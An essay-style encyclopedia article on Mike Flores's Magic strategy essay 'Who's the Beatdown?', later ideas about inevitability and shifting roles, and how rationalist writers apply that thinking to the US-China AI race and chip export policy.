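# "Who's the Beatdown?": Mike Flores's rule for choosing a role, and its use outside Magic

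## The 1999 essay and its argument

*Who's the Beatdown?* is a short essay on strategy in the card game Magic: The Gathering. Mike Flores, an American player and writer, published it on the website The Dojo in 1999. Library of Leng, an index of old Magic articles, gives the date as 13 April. Flores argues that when two similar decks meet, one player must attack and win soon, the other must defend and win later, and whoever picks the wrong role loses. Zvi Mowshowitz, another tournament player, later added the idea of inevitability, which belongs to the player who will win if the game goes long. Writers on general strategy and on the race to build advanced AI have since borrowed the rule.

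Flores is better known as a writer than as a player. According to MTG Wiki's *Mike Flores*, he is best known for this essay, and his best finish on the Pro Tour, the game's professional circuit, was 27th. He also edited The Dojo for a time. Frank Kusumoto started the site in 1995 to collect worthwhile posts from Usenet, the discussion groups of the early internet, and players soon began sending him articles and tournament reports directly. According to MTG Wiki's *The Dojo*, most of the best players of the day read the site and posted there. Kusumoto told Pete Hoefling in *The StarCityGames.com Interview* that its owners thought the business model was unsustainable, and the site did not last long after the essay appeared. The retailer StarCityGames.com later reprinted the best of its articles, including this one.

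Flores explains almost none of the cards because readers of The Dojo already knew them. Someone new to Magic needs to know a little about the game first.

### The Magic that the argument needs

*Magic and Loss, Part 1*, a history of Magic on filfre.net, describes how the game was played in the 1990s. Two players start at twenty life, and each tries to bring the other to zero. Each builds a deck in advance from a pool of hundreds of cards, so the two decks are rarely alike. Each player starts with seven cards in hand and draws one more every turn. Some cards are lands. A player may put down one land a turn, and each land yields one mana, which is needed to play everything else. Lands stay on the table, so both players have more mana to use as the game goes on. A player who spends all his mana on his own turn has none left to respond with on his opponent's.

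Creatures also stay on the table, and most can attack from the turn after they arrive. Each has one number for the damage it deals and another for the damage that kills it, so a 2/1 creature deals two damage and dies after taking one. The defending player may block with creatures, and any unblocked attacker deals its damage to that player's life total. The drawback of attacking, as the beginner's guide *How To Play Magic* explains, is that a creature that attacks on one turn cannot block on the opponent's next.

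Most of the other cards that matter here are either removal, which gets rid of an opponent's creatures, or permission, which cancels a spell as the opponent casts it. Players also call permission cards counterspells. Some cards have two uses. For one mana, Lightning Bolt deals three damage either to a creature, as removal, or to the opposing player.

Card advantage means having more useful cards than the opponent, either by drawing extra ones or by trading one card for several. It takes time to help, so a player who spends the early turns drawing cards may lose with a full hand. But a player who rushes out small creatures may run out of them while the opponent still has five life. Much of the game's strategy depends on which happens first.

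### The thesis and its scope

Tournament players classify decks by their usual strategy. A beatdown deck attacks with creatures that take little mana to play, while a control deck waits, using removal, counterspells and card drawing. Flores observes that these labels describe how a deck is played against most opponents. They do not determine how its owner should play it in a particular matchup, meaning a pairing of two specific decks considered apart from any single game. When two beatdown decks meet, one is slower, and its owner cannot win by playing it the usual way.

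He therefore has to take the control role, which means surviving the early attack and reaching a position where card advantage matters. The other player has the beatdown role and must kill his opponent first. Flores says the most common mistake he sees in tournaments is misassignment of role, or playing one role when the position requires the other. He adds that the player who makes this mistake is "inevitably the loser".

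In 1999 Flores limited the rule to "similar deck vs. similar deck" matchups and exempted the true mirror match, in which the two decks are really symmetrical, though people often repeat the rule as if it covered every game of Magic. Both limits make sense. When a swarm of small creatures meets a deck full of counterspells, it is obvious who should attack, and in a true mirror the decks give no basis for assigning different roles. Players are tempted to misjudge their role in matchups between these extremes, where both are used to the same role and only one of them can have it. Flores later dropped the first limit and applied the rule to decks with little in common in *Eight Core Principles of "Who's the Beatdown?"* (2012).

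### Al Tran's lost game

The main example is a game that Flores's teammate Al Tran lost at a Pro Tour qualifying tournament in Washington, D.C. Tran played small white creatures, which is normally an aggressive deck. His opponent played Sligh, a red deck that MTG Wiki's *World Championship Decks/1998* describes as roughly equal parts direct damage, aggressive creatures and land. Each had won a game, and the third would decide who reached the top eight.

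The opponent went first and played Jackal Pup, a 2/1 creature for one mana. Any damage the Pup takes is also dealt to its owner, according to Scryfall's *Jackal Pup*, an entry in an online card database. Tran held two copies of Swords to Plowshares, two Cursed Scrolls, an Honorable Passage and some land. Swords to Plowshares removes a creature for one mana, about as little as any removal spell requires, but the creature's controller gains life equal to its power, according to the official text in Gatherer's *Swords to Plowshares*.

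Tran did not use it. He took two damage from the Pup's first attack and still held back after a second Pup arrived, waiting until he drew a Lightning Bolt or had the mana to use a Scroll. According to Scryfall's *Cursed Scroll*, the Scroll's owner can use three mana each turn for a chance to deal two damage to any target, and the damage is certain if the owner has only one card in hand. Either card would have killed a Pup and damaged the opponent at the same time.

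On his second turn, Tran used one of his two mana to play a Scroll. The opponent untapped, played a third land and cast Ball Lightning. Scryfall's *Ball Lightning* describes a 6/1 creature that can attack immediately and goes to the discard pile at the end of the turn. Honorable Passage would have been the ideal answer, since it prevents the damage from one source and, if the source is red, deals that damage to the opponent. But Passage costs two mana and Tran had only one left, so he had to use a Swords on a creature that was about to die anyway. He got the game under control over the next few turns, then lost to Bolts.

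Flores calculates that using Swords on both Pups would have given the opponent four life. By waiting, Tran gave him six, for the Ball Lightning, and took at least eight damage from the Pups before he could deal with them. Flores reckons that if Tran had removed the Pups and saved Passage for the Ball Lightning, he would have entered the middle of the game on twenty life, with his own creatures starting to arrive. That total is slightly too high, because with two lands Tran could not have cast Passage and the second Swords in the same round, so the second Pup would have hit him once. He would have been on eighteen life, which supports Flores's argument just as well.

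The example is a good one because Tran's play made sense for a player trying to win a race. Such a player wants to wear down the opponent's life total, and four extra life means two more unblocked attacks by a two-power creature. That player should hate to spend Swords on a Pup and should like the idea of turning the Pup against its owner. But Tran could not win a race, because the Sligh deck was much faster.

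The play works out differently for a defender, who expects to win late, once the other side has run out of creatures. By then, the opponent's extra four life delays the win by only a turn or two. The defender mostly cannot regain his own life, and two Pups take another four of it every turn they stay on the table. Against Sligh he also needs life to spare late in the game, because Bolts can finish him after the last creature is gone, and the Sligh player in this matchup had more Bolts than Tran, as well as Scrolls of his own. Giving the opponent four life to remove two Pups is therefore a bad play in the beatdown role and a good one in the control role. The cards are the same in both cases, but a longer game favors the control player.

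The arithmetic is better evidence than the result, because one loss doesn't prove that Tran would have won in the other role. He did stabilize, and he might have survived if his opponent had drawn one fewer Bolt.

### The opposite error, and a correct choice

At the same tournament, Flores met a player who made the reverse mistake. Flores was playing High Tide, a blue deck that draws cards and cancels spells until it can produce a huge amount of mana and win in a single turn. His opponent was playing CounterSliver, which combines creatures called Slivers with spells that cancel the opponent's spells. Flores thought the matchup was dangerous for him.

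Both decks were full of counterspells and looked like control decks. Flores had at least as many counterspells as his opponent, and he had card drawing where his opponent had Slivers. His lands also included Thawing Glaciers, which fetches other lands from the deck and so guaranteed him one every turn. Flores writes that he was going to win the long game "every single time", so the Sliver player needed to end the game early. He should have put down several creatures with two or more power, attacked every turn, and kept mana in reserve to counter anything that looked threatening.

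Instead the opponent played one Sliver on his second turn, a single small attacker that gave Flores all the time he wanted. Two turns later he spent his mana on Worship, a card that keeps its owner from dying to damage as long as he has a creature. It was a sound defensive play, and Flores partly excuses it. Flores had won the first game with a creature and had otherwise shown mostly counterspells and card drawing, so the opponent may have expected more creatures. But Flores's High Tide deck did not need to deal damage. He cast Stroke of Genius, which can make a player lose by forcing him to draw more cards than his deck contains. The opponent had used his lands to cast Worship, so he could not respond.

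Flores takes his example of a player who chose correctly from the top eight of the 1998 US national championship, held that July in Columbus, Ohio, where David Price played Pacifico. Both had Sligh decks. Pacifico's was built to attack. Besides Jackal Pup and Ball Lightning, it had Goblin Vandal, Mogg Flunkies, Suq'Ata Lancer and Viashino Sandstalker, some of which can attack on the turn they arrive, and it had only three Cursed Scrolls. Price had more Scrolls, along with Fireslinger and Hammer of Bogardan, which could also deal damage repeatedly. His only real attackers were Jackal Pup and Ball Lightning.

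In one of their games, Price did very little besides play lands and Scrolls. He killed Pacifico's first creatures with blocks and Bolts and the later ones with the Scrolls, gained a small lead in cards, and won without hurrying. Price, who had won a Pro Tour event that March, played defensively even though his nickname, according to MTG Wiki's *David Price*, is "The King of Beatdown". The match also shows that two decks with the same name and many of the same cards can call for opposite plans, which a player who dismissed the pairing as a mirror match would have missed.

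### The three questions

To help a player find his role before the game teaches it to him, Flores offers three questions:

1. Who has more damage? Usually that player must take the beatdown role.
2. Who has more removal? Usually that player must take the control role.
3. Who has more permission and card drawing? Almost always that player must take the control role.

Flores's questions work well on his own cases. Pacifico had more damage and Price more removal. Flores had more card drawing than the Sliver player and at least as much permission. But answering the questions takes judgment about what a card is for, and counting cards is not always enough. Lightning Bolt, for example, can be damage or removal. In Tran's game, Flores treats Sligh's Bolts as damage, which is why Tran needed a healthy life total. When he discusses Sligh against a different opponent, he counts the same Bolts as removal.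 He is probably right both times, but a player must already understand the matchup fairly well to know which way to count them. Flores also doesn't say what to do when the answers point to different roles.

Flores later came to doubt the third question, which he had put most firmly. In 2012 he wrote that he was "fuzzy" on it and took exception to his own "almost always". His counterexample was Delver, a deck of blue creatures that need little mana. It has plenty of permission and may well draw more cards than a slower opponent, using spells that need almost no mana. By the third question, its player should therefore take the control role. But he wins by getting an attacker onto the table early and using permission to cancel whatever would stop it, and in the control role he would give up that speed.

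The CounterSliver player of 1999 was supposed to use his counterspells this way, so the essay already contained the basis for the objection. It went unnoticed because Flores's own deck had even more of the cards counted in the third question. A counterspell gives its player time, but whether that time helps him depends on the rest of his deck.

### Suicide Black and the slogan

Near the end of the essay, Flores condenses his rule into the slogan "Misassignment of Role = Game Loss," which directly follows an example that fits it badly.

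The example is Sligh against Suicide Black, a deck of creatures that are very powerful for their mana cost because they injure their own controller. Flesh Reaver is a 4/4 for two mana, playable when most creatures are half that size. But according to Scryfall's *Flesh Reaver*, whenever it deals damage to a creature or an opponent, it deals the same amount to its controller. The deck also has Hatred, which lets its caster pay any amount of life to add that amount to one creature's power for the turn. A player on twenty life with a two-power creature can therefore pay eighteen and kill an opponent who is also on twenty in a single attack. Players measure a deck's speed by how soon it would win if the opponent did nothing. Flores puts Sligh at about turn four, and Suicide Black at turn two or three with a good draw.

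So Suicide Black has more damage and Sligh has more removal. By Flores's questions, the Suicide Black player should attack, but Flores argues that attacking is too dangerous for him. He loses four life each time a Reaver connects, which brings him closer to dying to Sligh's Bolts. Hatred is worse. The life is part of the cost of casting it, and a ruling in magiccards.info's *Hatred* confirms that a player who pays it does not get it back if the spell fails. If he pays eighteen life and is left with two, a single Incinerate, a red spell much like Lightning Bolt, will kill him before his creature does any damage. He therefore keeps his best cards in his hand and tries to defend with a deck that has little removal and was not built to defend. Flores says Sligh "invariably wins", at least when it gets a decent draw.

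This player has not misjudged his role. He can answer every question correctly and still lose, and switching to the other role may only delay the loss. The slogan is still true if taken strictly, because it means only that misassignment leads to defeat, which leaves room for other ways of losing. But players are likely to infer that a loss in a close matchup points to a misassigned role and that the right role would have won. That inference fails because some positions are bad in both roles. Flores loosely defined this condition in 2012, calling it a terrible matchup when an opponent completely undermines the role a deck is supposed to play.

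Even read strictly, the slogan claims too much. If Price had raced and Pacifico had sat back, both would have misassigned their roles, but they could not both have lost. Luck also affects the outcome of any card game. Flores is more careful when he discusses an actual match, writing that Price "might not have won" if he had tried to race. That is a claim about odds, and the examples support it. However, they are a handful of games and matchups, recounted by a strong partisan who played in one of them, and nobody counted how often players in the wrong role lost.

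The Suicide Black player can improve his position between the games of a match, when tournament players may swap in cards from a sideboard, a small set of spare cards. He can replace many of the cards that damage him with removal and ways to gain life. This changes the answers to the first two questions, because he now has less damage and more removal. He was going to be pushed into the control role anyway, but now his deck can perform it. Flores rates his chances after the swap as much improved, though still not great.

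## Inevitability and roles that change during a game

A sideboard lets the Suicide Black player change roles between games. Zvi Mowshowitz's sequel, *Who's the Beatdown II: Multitasking*, covers how roles change during a game. Flores mentions it in *Shoulders of Giants* (2013), his list of great Magic articles for Wizards of the Coast, the game's publisher. He gives the sequel's publisher as Brainburst Premium/TCGPlayer and says he has often thought it better than the original.

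### Who wins a long game

When Flores restated his rule in 2012, he quoted the sequel's central definition: a player has inevitability exactly when "from the current position they will win a long game". A player has inevitability in a matchup when they have it on turn one. Inevitability in a matchup therefore depends on the two decks, but during a game it also depends on what the players have done so far.

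The 1999 essay describes inevitability, without using the word, in the game between High Tide and CounterSliver. Mowshowitz argues that inevitability matters more than who is attacking. Attacking is only a way to end the game soon, which the player who would lose a long game needs to do. The opponent can also attack when it is safe, but loses nothing by waiting.

Wizards of the Coast's *What are you waiting for?* (2014), a teaching article, defines inevitability more strictly. A player has it only if his late game almost always beats his opponent's, so powerful cards and plenty of card advantage are not enough. The article's test is to imagine that both players draw thirty cards and get a hundred free mana every turn, and ask who wins. Usually it is the player whose cards cost more mana. But a red deck may contain enough damage spells to take an opponent from twenty life to zero, and a player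 who has been discarding his own deck may run out of cards first.

The test helps explain why control decks contain so few cards that can win the game. In 2013 many white-blue control players relied on two or three copies of Elspeth, Sun's Champion, a strong card that some opponents could remove, so they could run out of ways to win however many extra cards they drew. Some switched to a single Ætherling, a creature that is nearly impossible to kill, or a single Elixir of Immortality, which shuffles its owner's discard pile back into the deck. Both are poor cards to draw early, but one copy is enough to win a long game, and the rest of the deck can go toward surviving until then. Ivan Floch won Pro Tour Magic 2015 with one Elixir and no creatures, and his opponents usually conceded before he had beaten them.

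Even a player with such a deck can lose his inevitability in the first few turns. Flores imagines a control player who faces one small red creature on the first turn and another on the second. He holds two low-mana damage spells, each able to kill one of the creatures, and Day of Judgment, which destroys all creatures but needs four mana. If he waits for Day of Judgment, he uses one card to destroy two. But Flores estimates that he also takes six to twelve damage, and perhaps nineteen if his fourth land comes late. With so little life left, against a deck with damage spells of its own, he may no longer be the player who would win a long game.

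### Degrees of inevitability

Mowshowitz treats inevitability as a matter of degree, although his definition is worded as all or nothing. The long game may favor one player slightly or overwhelmingly, and knowing which helps a player decide how much risk to take. In Flores's 1999 essay, by contrast, a player either had to attack or did not.

Suppose an attacker has five turns to win and loses if the game lasts longer. If he plays aggressively, he has a 15% chance of winning on each turn. The probability that he fails five times in a row is 0.85⁵, or about 44%, so he wins about 56% of games. If he plays cautiously and has only a 5% chance each turn, he wins about 23%. The difference of ten percentage points on each turn may seem small, but it lowers his chance of winning the game by about 33 points.

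Now suppose he has a 30% chance of winning if the game goes long. With aggressive play, 44% of games go long, and winning 30% of those brings his total to about 69%. With cautious play, 77% of games go long, and his total rises to about 46%. Aggression is still right, but its advantage has shrunk from 33 percentage points to 23.

These figures make aggression look better than it is, because they assume that attacking doesn't reduce the attacker's chances later. In practice, he may run out of creatures or leave himself without blockers. Suppose that aggressive play ruins his long game completely and cautious play preserves it. The two plans are then equally good if his chance of winning the long game is about 43%, and above that he should be patient. So a player can be the underdog in a long game and still be wrong to rush. "The player without inevitability must attack" is a good rule when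 the long game is nearly hopeless, but doubtful when it is only somewhat unfavorable.

### Competing for a role, and holding both

In the 1999 essay, the decks determine the roles, and each player's job is to recognize his own. Mowshowitz describes players competing for the roles. Flores adopted this idea in 2012, advising players to look for a way to take the role their opponent wants. An opponent who doesn't notice will keep making plays that suit the role he has lost. Flores also recalls that he and Mowshowitz once defined the best deck as the one that could play both roles in the most matchups.

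His example is advice he gave to Patrick Chapin, a professional player whose control deck had trouble with Humans, a fast creature deck. Humans produced so many creatures that removing them one at a time was a losing trade, and a card that destroyed them all came too late on turn four. Flores suggested that Chapin use his sideboard to put one enormous creature into play on turn four instead, forcing the Humans player to find an answer. Chapin did not adopt the plan, so the example illustrates the idea but is not evidence that it works.

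A player who competes successfully may end up with both roles. Mowshowitz's example is Merfolk Looter, a small blue creature that lets its owner draw a card and then discard one each turn. The owner exchanges his worst cards for new ones, so a long game favors him more each turn the Looter survives. If his other creatures are also winning the fight on the table, his opponent can neither wait nor race.

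Flores admits he had not realized in 1999 that one deck could be both the beatdown and the control. His example is Caleb Durward's deck, which consisted mostly of removal and Snapcaster Mages, creatures that let their owner reuse a spell. He matches it against a deck of small creatures with no way to deal damage directly. The creature player ought to attack, but his attackers keep dying, and he has no cards to defend with instead. Durward can then play Liliana of the Veil, a card that stays on the table and that the other player could attack only with creatures, which he no longer has. Eventually Durward draws a creature of his own and wins with it. In some of the games Flores watched, Durward lost more life from casting his own removal than he lost to his opponent.

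Like the Suicide Black player, the creature player has not misjudged his role. He is losing because Durward has taken it from him.

Mowshowitz also considers an attacker who is already ahead, using the example of Countersliver, the same kind of deck that Flores beat in 1999. The Countersliver player may begin as the attacker against a slower deck. Once a few Slivers are dealing damage every turn, he wins if nothing changes, so he can switch to defending his lead while the Slivers keep attacking. He can stop adding creatures, keep his mana free and counter whatever his opponent tries. The opponent may have the better late game in theory, but now he has to force something through before he dies.

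Some later writers have redefined "beatdown" to fit cases like this. The Mana Base's *Who's the Beatdown Still Relevant After Almost 25 Years* defines the beatdown as whoever will win if the game continues exactly as it is. That fits the Sliver player who is ahead, but it is close to Mowshowitz's definition of inevitability, which the control player has in most matchups. By The Mana Base's definition, Flores's High Tide deck would have been the beatdown from the first turn, even though its whole plan was to wait.

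Mowshowitz's general principle, that a player should know what each side must accomplish to win, avoids the trouble with labels. Star City Games' *Pondering Inevitability and Its Effects* applies the same method to a matchup between Goblins, a fast creature deck, and Desire, a combination deck that assembles particular cards and wins in a single turn. The Goblins player must slow Desire down and deal twenty damage as quickly as possible. The Desire player must assemble his cards, a task the matchup does not change. Since Goblins cannot win the race, Desire has inevitability. Chad Ellis, another Magic writer, had credited Goblins with "a form of inevitability in the short term". The article accepts his description of the matchup but not the phrase, which contradicts Mowshowitz's definition of inevitability.

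### Flores's second division of decks

Desire fits the two roles awkwardly. Its player benefits from a longer game, as a control player does, but may have little interest in what the opponent is doing. In *The Limit of Interactivity* (2005), Flores proposed two other categories that suit such decks better. A non-interactive deck tries to win regardless of the opponent's plan, while an interactive deck gets its advantage by beating the opponent's particular cards. Flores built on the player Brian Kowal's observation that the powerful combination decks of 1999 did badly when an opponent attacked fast enough to make them respond.

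Flores compares two red creature decks, both beatdown by the old terms. Goblins can kill on the third turn. Red Deck Wins is much less powerful, but nearly all its cards cost one mana, and many of them interfere with the opponent by killing his creatures or keeping him short of land. Red Deck Wins beats Goblins with plays like Magma Jet on a Goblin Piledriver. The two cards cost the same, but the Jet deals two damage, while the Piledriver can deal twenty-two if it lives to attack alongside enough other Goblins. Goblins wins when Red Deck Wins runs out of answers, because some of the Goblins deck's creatures bring extra cards with them.

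The two-role model works for this pairing, since Red Deck Wins has more removal and should take the control role. That role works because low-mana answers cancel high-mana threats, as the new categories help to show. The categories also expose a weakness in counting cards by type. When two white-blue control decks meet, Flores says, the player who draws the white cards typically loses. White supplies the removal and life gain, which look like control cards but do little against an opponent with hardly any creatures. The blue cards counter spells and find more land.

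Flores therefore concludes that it is generally better to be the control. This makes more sense as advice on building a deck than as advice during a game, where it would contradict his own rule because one of the two players usually has to be the beatdown. Even for deck building, the only support is Tran's lost game, two pairings of decks, and Flores's experience. Flores adds that forcing an opponent to interact wins only if it happens fast enough. He suspects that one popular land, Windswept Heath, held Red Deck Wins back at a large tournament in Boston because the deck's land-attacking cards could do so little to it.

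Almost at once, a player of Vintage, a format that allows the most powerful old cards, challenged the definition in a reply on Star City Games. The player's example was Trinisphere, which makes every spell cost at least three mana. It affects both players and forces combination decks to respond, so it is interactive by Flores's definition. Yet the main complaint about the card was that it was non-interactive, because opponents could hardly play. Flores had answered an earlier version of the objection by saying that he had described a similar card only as a foil to one card in one deck. That doesn't resolve the objection, because the definition covers Trinisphere whatever he meant by his example.

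The same writer examines more than a dozen Vintage decks and finds that all of them use their interactive cards either to shut the opponent out or to protect a winning combination. He also asks why the best deck shouldn't be the one that avoids the most interaction. Both points count against Flores's categories, but they don't affect the older question of timing, because a player with Trinisphere on the table still has to win before his opponent escapes its effect.

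### Initiative, and the turn on which a role changes

In CoolStuffInc's *Revisiting Who's the Beatdown?*, Chingsung Chang objects that players make decisions in situations, and that the matchup matters only through the situations it creates. Chang borrows the term initiative from chess and Go, where it means the ability to dictate play. He distinguishes matchup initiative, which belongs to the deck Flores would call the beatdown, from situational initiative, which belongs to whoever is dictating play at the moment and can pass back and forth.

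Chang's example is an early turn in a game between a red attacking deck and a white-blue control deck. The red player is on nineteen life with one Goblin Guide, a 2/2 creature, and the white-blue player is on sixteen. But the white-blue player has a wall to block with, and his hand contains two counterspells, two removal cards, a source of card advantage and three more lands. The red player has matchup initiative, and the white-blue player has situational initiative. To find who has situational initiative in other positions, Chang asks whether either player has far more mana, too many cards on the table to ignore, or one card that dominates the game.

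The players keep their roles in this example. The red player would still lose a long game, so he still has to attack, but his chance of success has changed. Situational initiative is a good measure of that chance, and the 1999 essay has no such measure. However, Chang's advice to exploit the advantage before it disappears fits the red player better, because the white-blue player can safely wait.

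Roles do change in the cases Adrian Sullivan discusses. In *The Crossroads*, he tells players to ask how they expect to win from the present position, and to slow the game down if they would win a long one and speed it up if they would win a short one. He did not ask this in a game at Pro Tour Battle for Zendikar. At sixteen life, he attacked with a large flying creature for five damage because two attacks would set up a quick win. His opponent then played a card that made his creatures bigger and hit back for seven. Sullivan nearly recovered, but died to a spell that dealt exactly enough damage. The opponent was still on fifteen life, so the attack had achieved nothing. Sullivan's deck had five cards that gained life and a very strong late game, and he concluded that he should have kept the creature at home to block.

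In the second game his opponent had Burn, a deck of damage spells that is normally the beatdown. Sullivan drew a fast hand of creatures and decided that he was the beatdown, even though playing his second land in time cost him life. His opponent also saw himself as the beatdown, and both attacked. Sullivan won with one life left, and only because his opponent failed to draw a spell on his last turn. The result was too close to show which player, if either, had misjudged his role. Sullivan concludes only that he considered the question in the game he won and missed it in the game he lost.

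Even the order of play can give the players different roles. Flores exempted the true mirror match from his rule in 1999, but in 2012 he pointed out that even there the players are not in identical positions. When two red decks meet, the player who goes first has more reason to attack, while the player who goes second has drawn an extra card and so has more room to spend mana on preventing damage. This removes much of the need for the exemption.

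### A sliding scale of roles

In MTG Arena Zone's *Roles of Engagement*, a player writing as j2sjosh replaces the two roles with seven. He argues that differences between decks no longer do much to settle who takes which role, because tournament players copy one another's lists and most decks built from newly opened packs fall between attack and defense. His scale runs from defense to attack. The first role is the control player, who makes almost no attacks. The second attacks with a creature he would not have needed as a blocker, and the third thinks the danger has passed and sends a single attacker. In the fourth, both players attack equally. The fifth attacks but keeps some creatures back, the sixth is the full beatdown, and the seventh will die next turn and attacks with everything.

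The scale is most useful for small decisions. In one game j2sjosh had a 2/2 and a 3/3, and his opponent's only blocker was tapped, so it could not block. The 2/2 looked able to deal two damage without risk, and people watching criticized him for not attacking with it. He kept it back to block because his opponent's deck was fast and his own had the better late game. The opponent next played a creature that could have attacked at once for four damage, but attacking into two possible blockers would have meant a bad trade. j2sjosh went on to win with three life left, so that attack would have killed him if it had gone unblocked. Sullivan faced much the same choice and attacked. Both men picked their games for the lesson, and two games prove little, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the results, because two damage is worth very little to a player who expects to win late from almost any life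 total.

Most of the scale divides Flores's distinction into finer steps, from the player who most wants a long game to the player who cannot survive another turn. The middle is harder to reconcile with the original rule, because both players can be the beatdown without either having misjudged anything. This happens when one attacks in the air and the other on the ground, and each would win at about the same time. It can also happen when a combination deck meets a fast red one. Either player might gain by slowing the other down, but only with the right cards, and j2sjosh notes that this often has to wait until after sideboarding.

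The two roles also depend on there being only two players. If one would lose a long game, the other would win it. With three or more players that no longer follows, and a player who uses his cards to kill one opponent may only be helping another. *Mining The Crystal Quarry*, which applies Flores's rule to multiplayer Magic, therefore adds a third role and treats it as equally important.

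## Use by rationalist writers and in arguments about the AI race

The two roles fit StarCraft II more easily than they fit multiplayer Magic, because StarCraft II players usually compete one against one. In this computer war game, each player builds an economy and an army at the same time. A player can attack early with a few soldiers, or put money into growth and fight later. A tournament Magic player adapted Flores's essay to StarCraft II in an article also called *Who's The Beatdown?* on the StarCraft site Team Liquid, and hoped to write a series applying Magic theory to the game.

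Rationalists are a loose community centered on the website LessWrong, and they also borrow from Magic. They study how to reason and decide better, and many have long worried about advanced AI. Mowshowitz is one of them. According to the encyclopedia article *Zvi Mowshowitz*, he sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, founded the think tank Balsa Research, and writes a blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, about AI, economics and COVID-19. By 2026 he was publishing five or more long posts a week, according to *Pick Your Poison*, the notes to his eleventh interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

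There seems to be no well-known essay in which he or another rationalist casts the United States and China as beatdown and control, though his background might lead readers to expect one from him. The notes to another of his interviews, The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's Mic Works!*, refer to AI's "middle game" and "end-game", but those are chess terms for stages of a game and don't assign roles to the players.

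LessWrong members did discuss a different Magic essay, John Rizzo's "Stuck in the Middle with Bruce", which is about people's need to lose. CronoDAS recommended it in a post of the same name. A commenter explained one of its examples for readers who did not play Magic. Players may exchange a bad opening hand for a new one with one card fewer, but most keep hands they should exchange, accepting a large risk to avoid a small certain loss. That lesson is easy to apply outside Magic because it concerns a habit of mind.

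Flores's rule is harder to apply outside Magic because it only fits contests that meet four conditions. There must be two sides, one side must win only if the other loses, a long game must favor one of them, and each must be able to speed up or slow down the contest. Mowshowitz and others have argued over all four conditions in the case of the AI race, but they don't cite Flores or make the comparison with his roles.

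### The dispute over chip exports

In May 2025 the Trump administration was abandoning a Biden-era rule that limited exports of advanced AI chips to some countries more strictly than to others. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said that the rule hindered the adoption of American technology and that such regulation would make the United States lose the race with China.

Mowshowitz (2025), in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, answered that Sacks had the wrong race in mind. He wrote that if the government put winning first, the least it could do was "try and actually win it". He argued that the race that matters is to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the outcome depends much more on who has the chips than on who sells them. Chips sold to Malaysia or the Gulf states could end up in China. Nvidia, the main American chip designer,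 could already sell everything it produced to Western buyers, so each chip that went to China was also one fewer for the United States and its allies.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called this bizarre in a comment on the post. He thought that people who reason abstractly often see a slide toward a bad outcome as inevitable, and then feel almost offended when others don't follow it. He compared Mowshowitz to the engineer in an old joke who lies under a jammed guillotine and tells the executioners what is wrong with it. If the United States was weakening itself in a race that nobody should run, Ngo asked, why urge it to stop? He thought such advice worked against international cooperation.

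Another commenter, orthonormal, defended Mowshowitz and argued that he was writing for people who wanted the United States to build superintelligence before China but opposed chip controls. On this reading, Mowshowitz wanted neither government to build it soon, but he could still show these people that their goal required the controls.

The defense is only partly right. Mowshowitz says he disagrees with putting victory over China ahead of human survival, but he also writes that he strongly wants America to have the lead in the most capable AI, including superintelligence. He distinguishes having a lead from going as fast as possible, which resembles his old advice that a Countersliver player who is ahead should defend his lead. This distinction does not answer Ngo's worry about how the argument affects its audience. Officials who accept that a race requires chip controls may become more committed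 to the race.

Flores's rule has the same limitation. It covers how to play a game that two players have already started, and Ngo was asking whether to play. Mowshowitz did not reply to Ngo in the thread, but his view of the exports did not soften. The notes to a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, list chip exports to China among the policy missteps that had increased assessments of risk.

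### Two sides and one winner

In the AI race, "the United States" refers to several companies that are also racing one another. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a 2026 survey of the American laboratories, reports that Elon Musk's xAI could not make use of its giant Colossus 1 data center and was handing it to Anthropic, a competitor. Nvidia profits from selling to both sides, so it does not belong to either in the way a player does. As in multiplayer Magic, a third party can benefit from a fight between two others, and in Mowshowitz's account that third party may be the AI itself.

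Even with only two sides, it isn't clear that either can win. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the rationalist writer Scott Alexander considers the race for electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. Alexander allows that AI could be an exception if its abilities grow very suddenly, because a short lead might then be decisive.

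Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's plan *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, has since described the competition in terms that don't quite fit a race. In Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, he compares the two countries to ships on the open sea, heading for a destination that neither can identify, though he still thinks arriving first is probably an advantage. A Magic player knows from the start that the opponent's life total must reach zero and can count how many attacks that will take, but nobody can make the equivalent calculation for AI without knowing where the finish is.

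The two governments also seem to have different goals. According to JPMorganChase, the American strategy is to lead in the most advanced hardware and models, while China's increasingly centers on deployment. If both succeeded on their own terms, there would be no loss for Flores's rule to explain.

### Who gains from delay

Even if the AI race is a two-sided contest with one winner, assigning the roles requires knowing which country a long game favors.

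Alexander gives the most detailed answer in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025. He estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute (the total processing power of the chips in use) as China, and thinks this gives it a lead of one to two years. China's plan, which observers call "fast follow", is to accept that lag for about ten years while it learns to make advanced chips. Meanwhile, it would copy or steal what it can and use slightly older AI in factories, robots and weapons.

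Alexander expects China to compete seriously on compute by about 2035 and most likely to lead by a wide margin afterward. It has more manufacturing and energy, and he thinks its government is better at getting things built. Its chips should also be cheaper. He puts Nvidia's profit margin on advanced chips sold in America at 90%, so if China could make equally good chips and sold them near cost, American buyers would pay about ten times as much for theirs. If America does not have superintelligence by then, he writes, "we are in trouble".

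In the terms Mowshowitz used for Magic, China would have inevitability and play control, and the United States would be the beatdown. Mowshowitz's own argument about chips fits these roles, since he thinks China's advantage in energy could in time reverse the American lead, provided China can get the chips.

However, which role suits each country depends on when superintelligence arrives, if it ever does. Alexander says that most Chinese leaders do not believe in it, and that they would be much less relaxed about a lag of a year or two if they did. If it arrives in the next few years and lets its owner dominate everyone else, China will lose while it waits. If it doesn't arrive before 2035, the United States will have spent its early advantage on an attack that could not win. Each country can reasonably think that the other has chosen the wrong role. Magic players can settle such a question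 by reading the cards, but how powerful superintelligence would be is still in dispute.

Knowing who is ahead now doesn't help much in judging inevitability, which concerns who would win later. In December 2026 the strongest public models are American. The best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail by some months. That is roughly the position both writers described in 2025.

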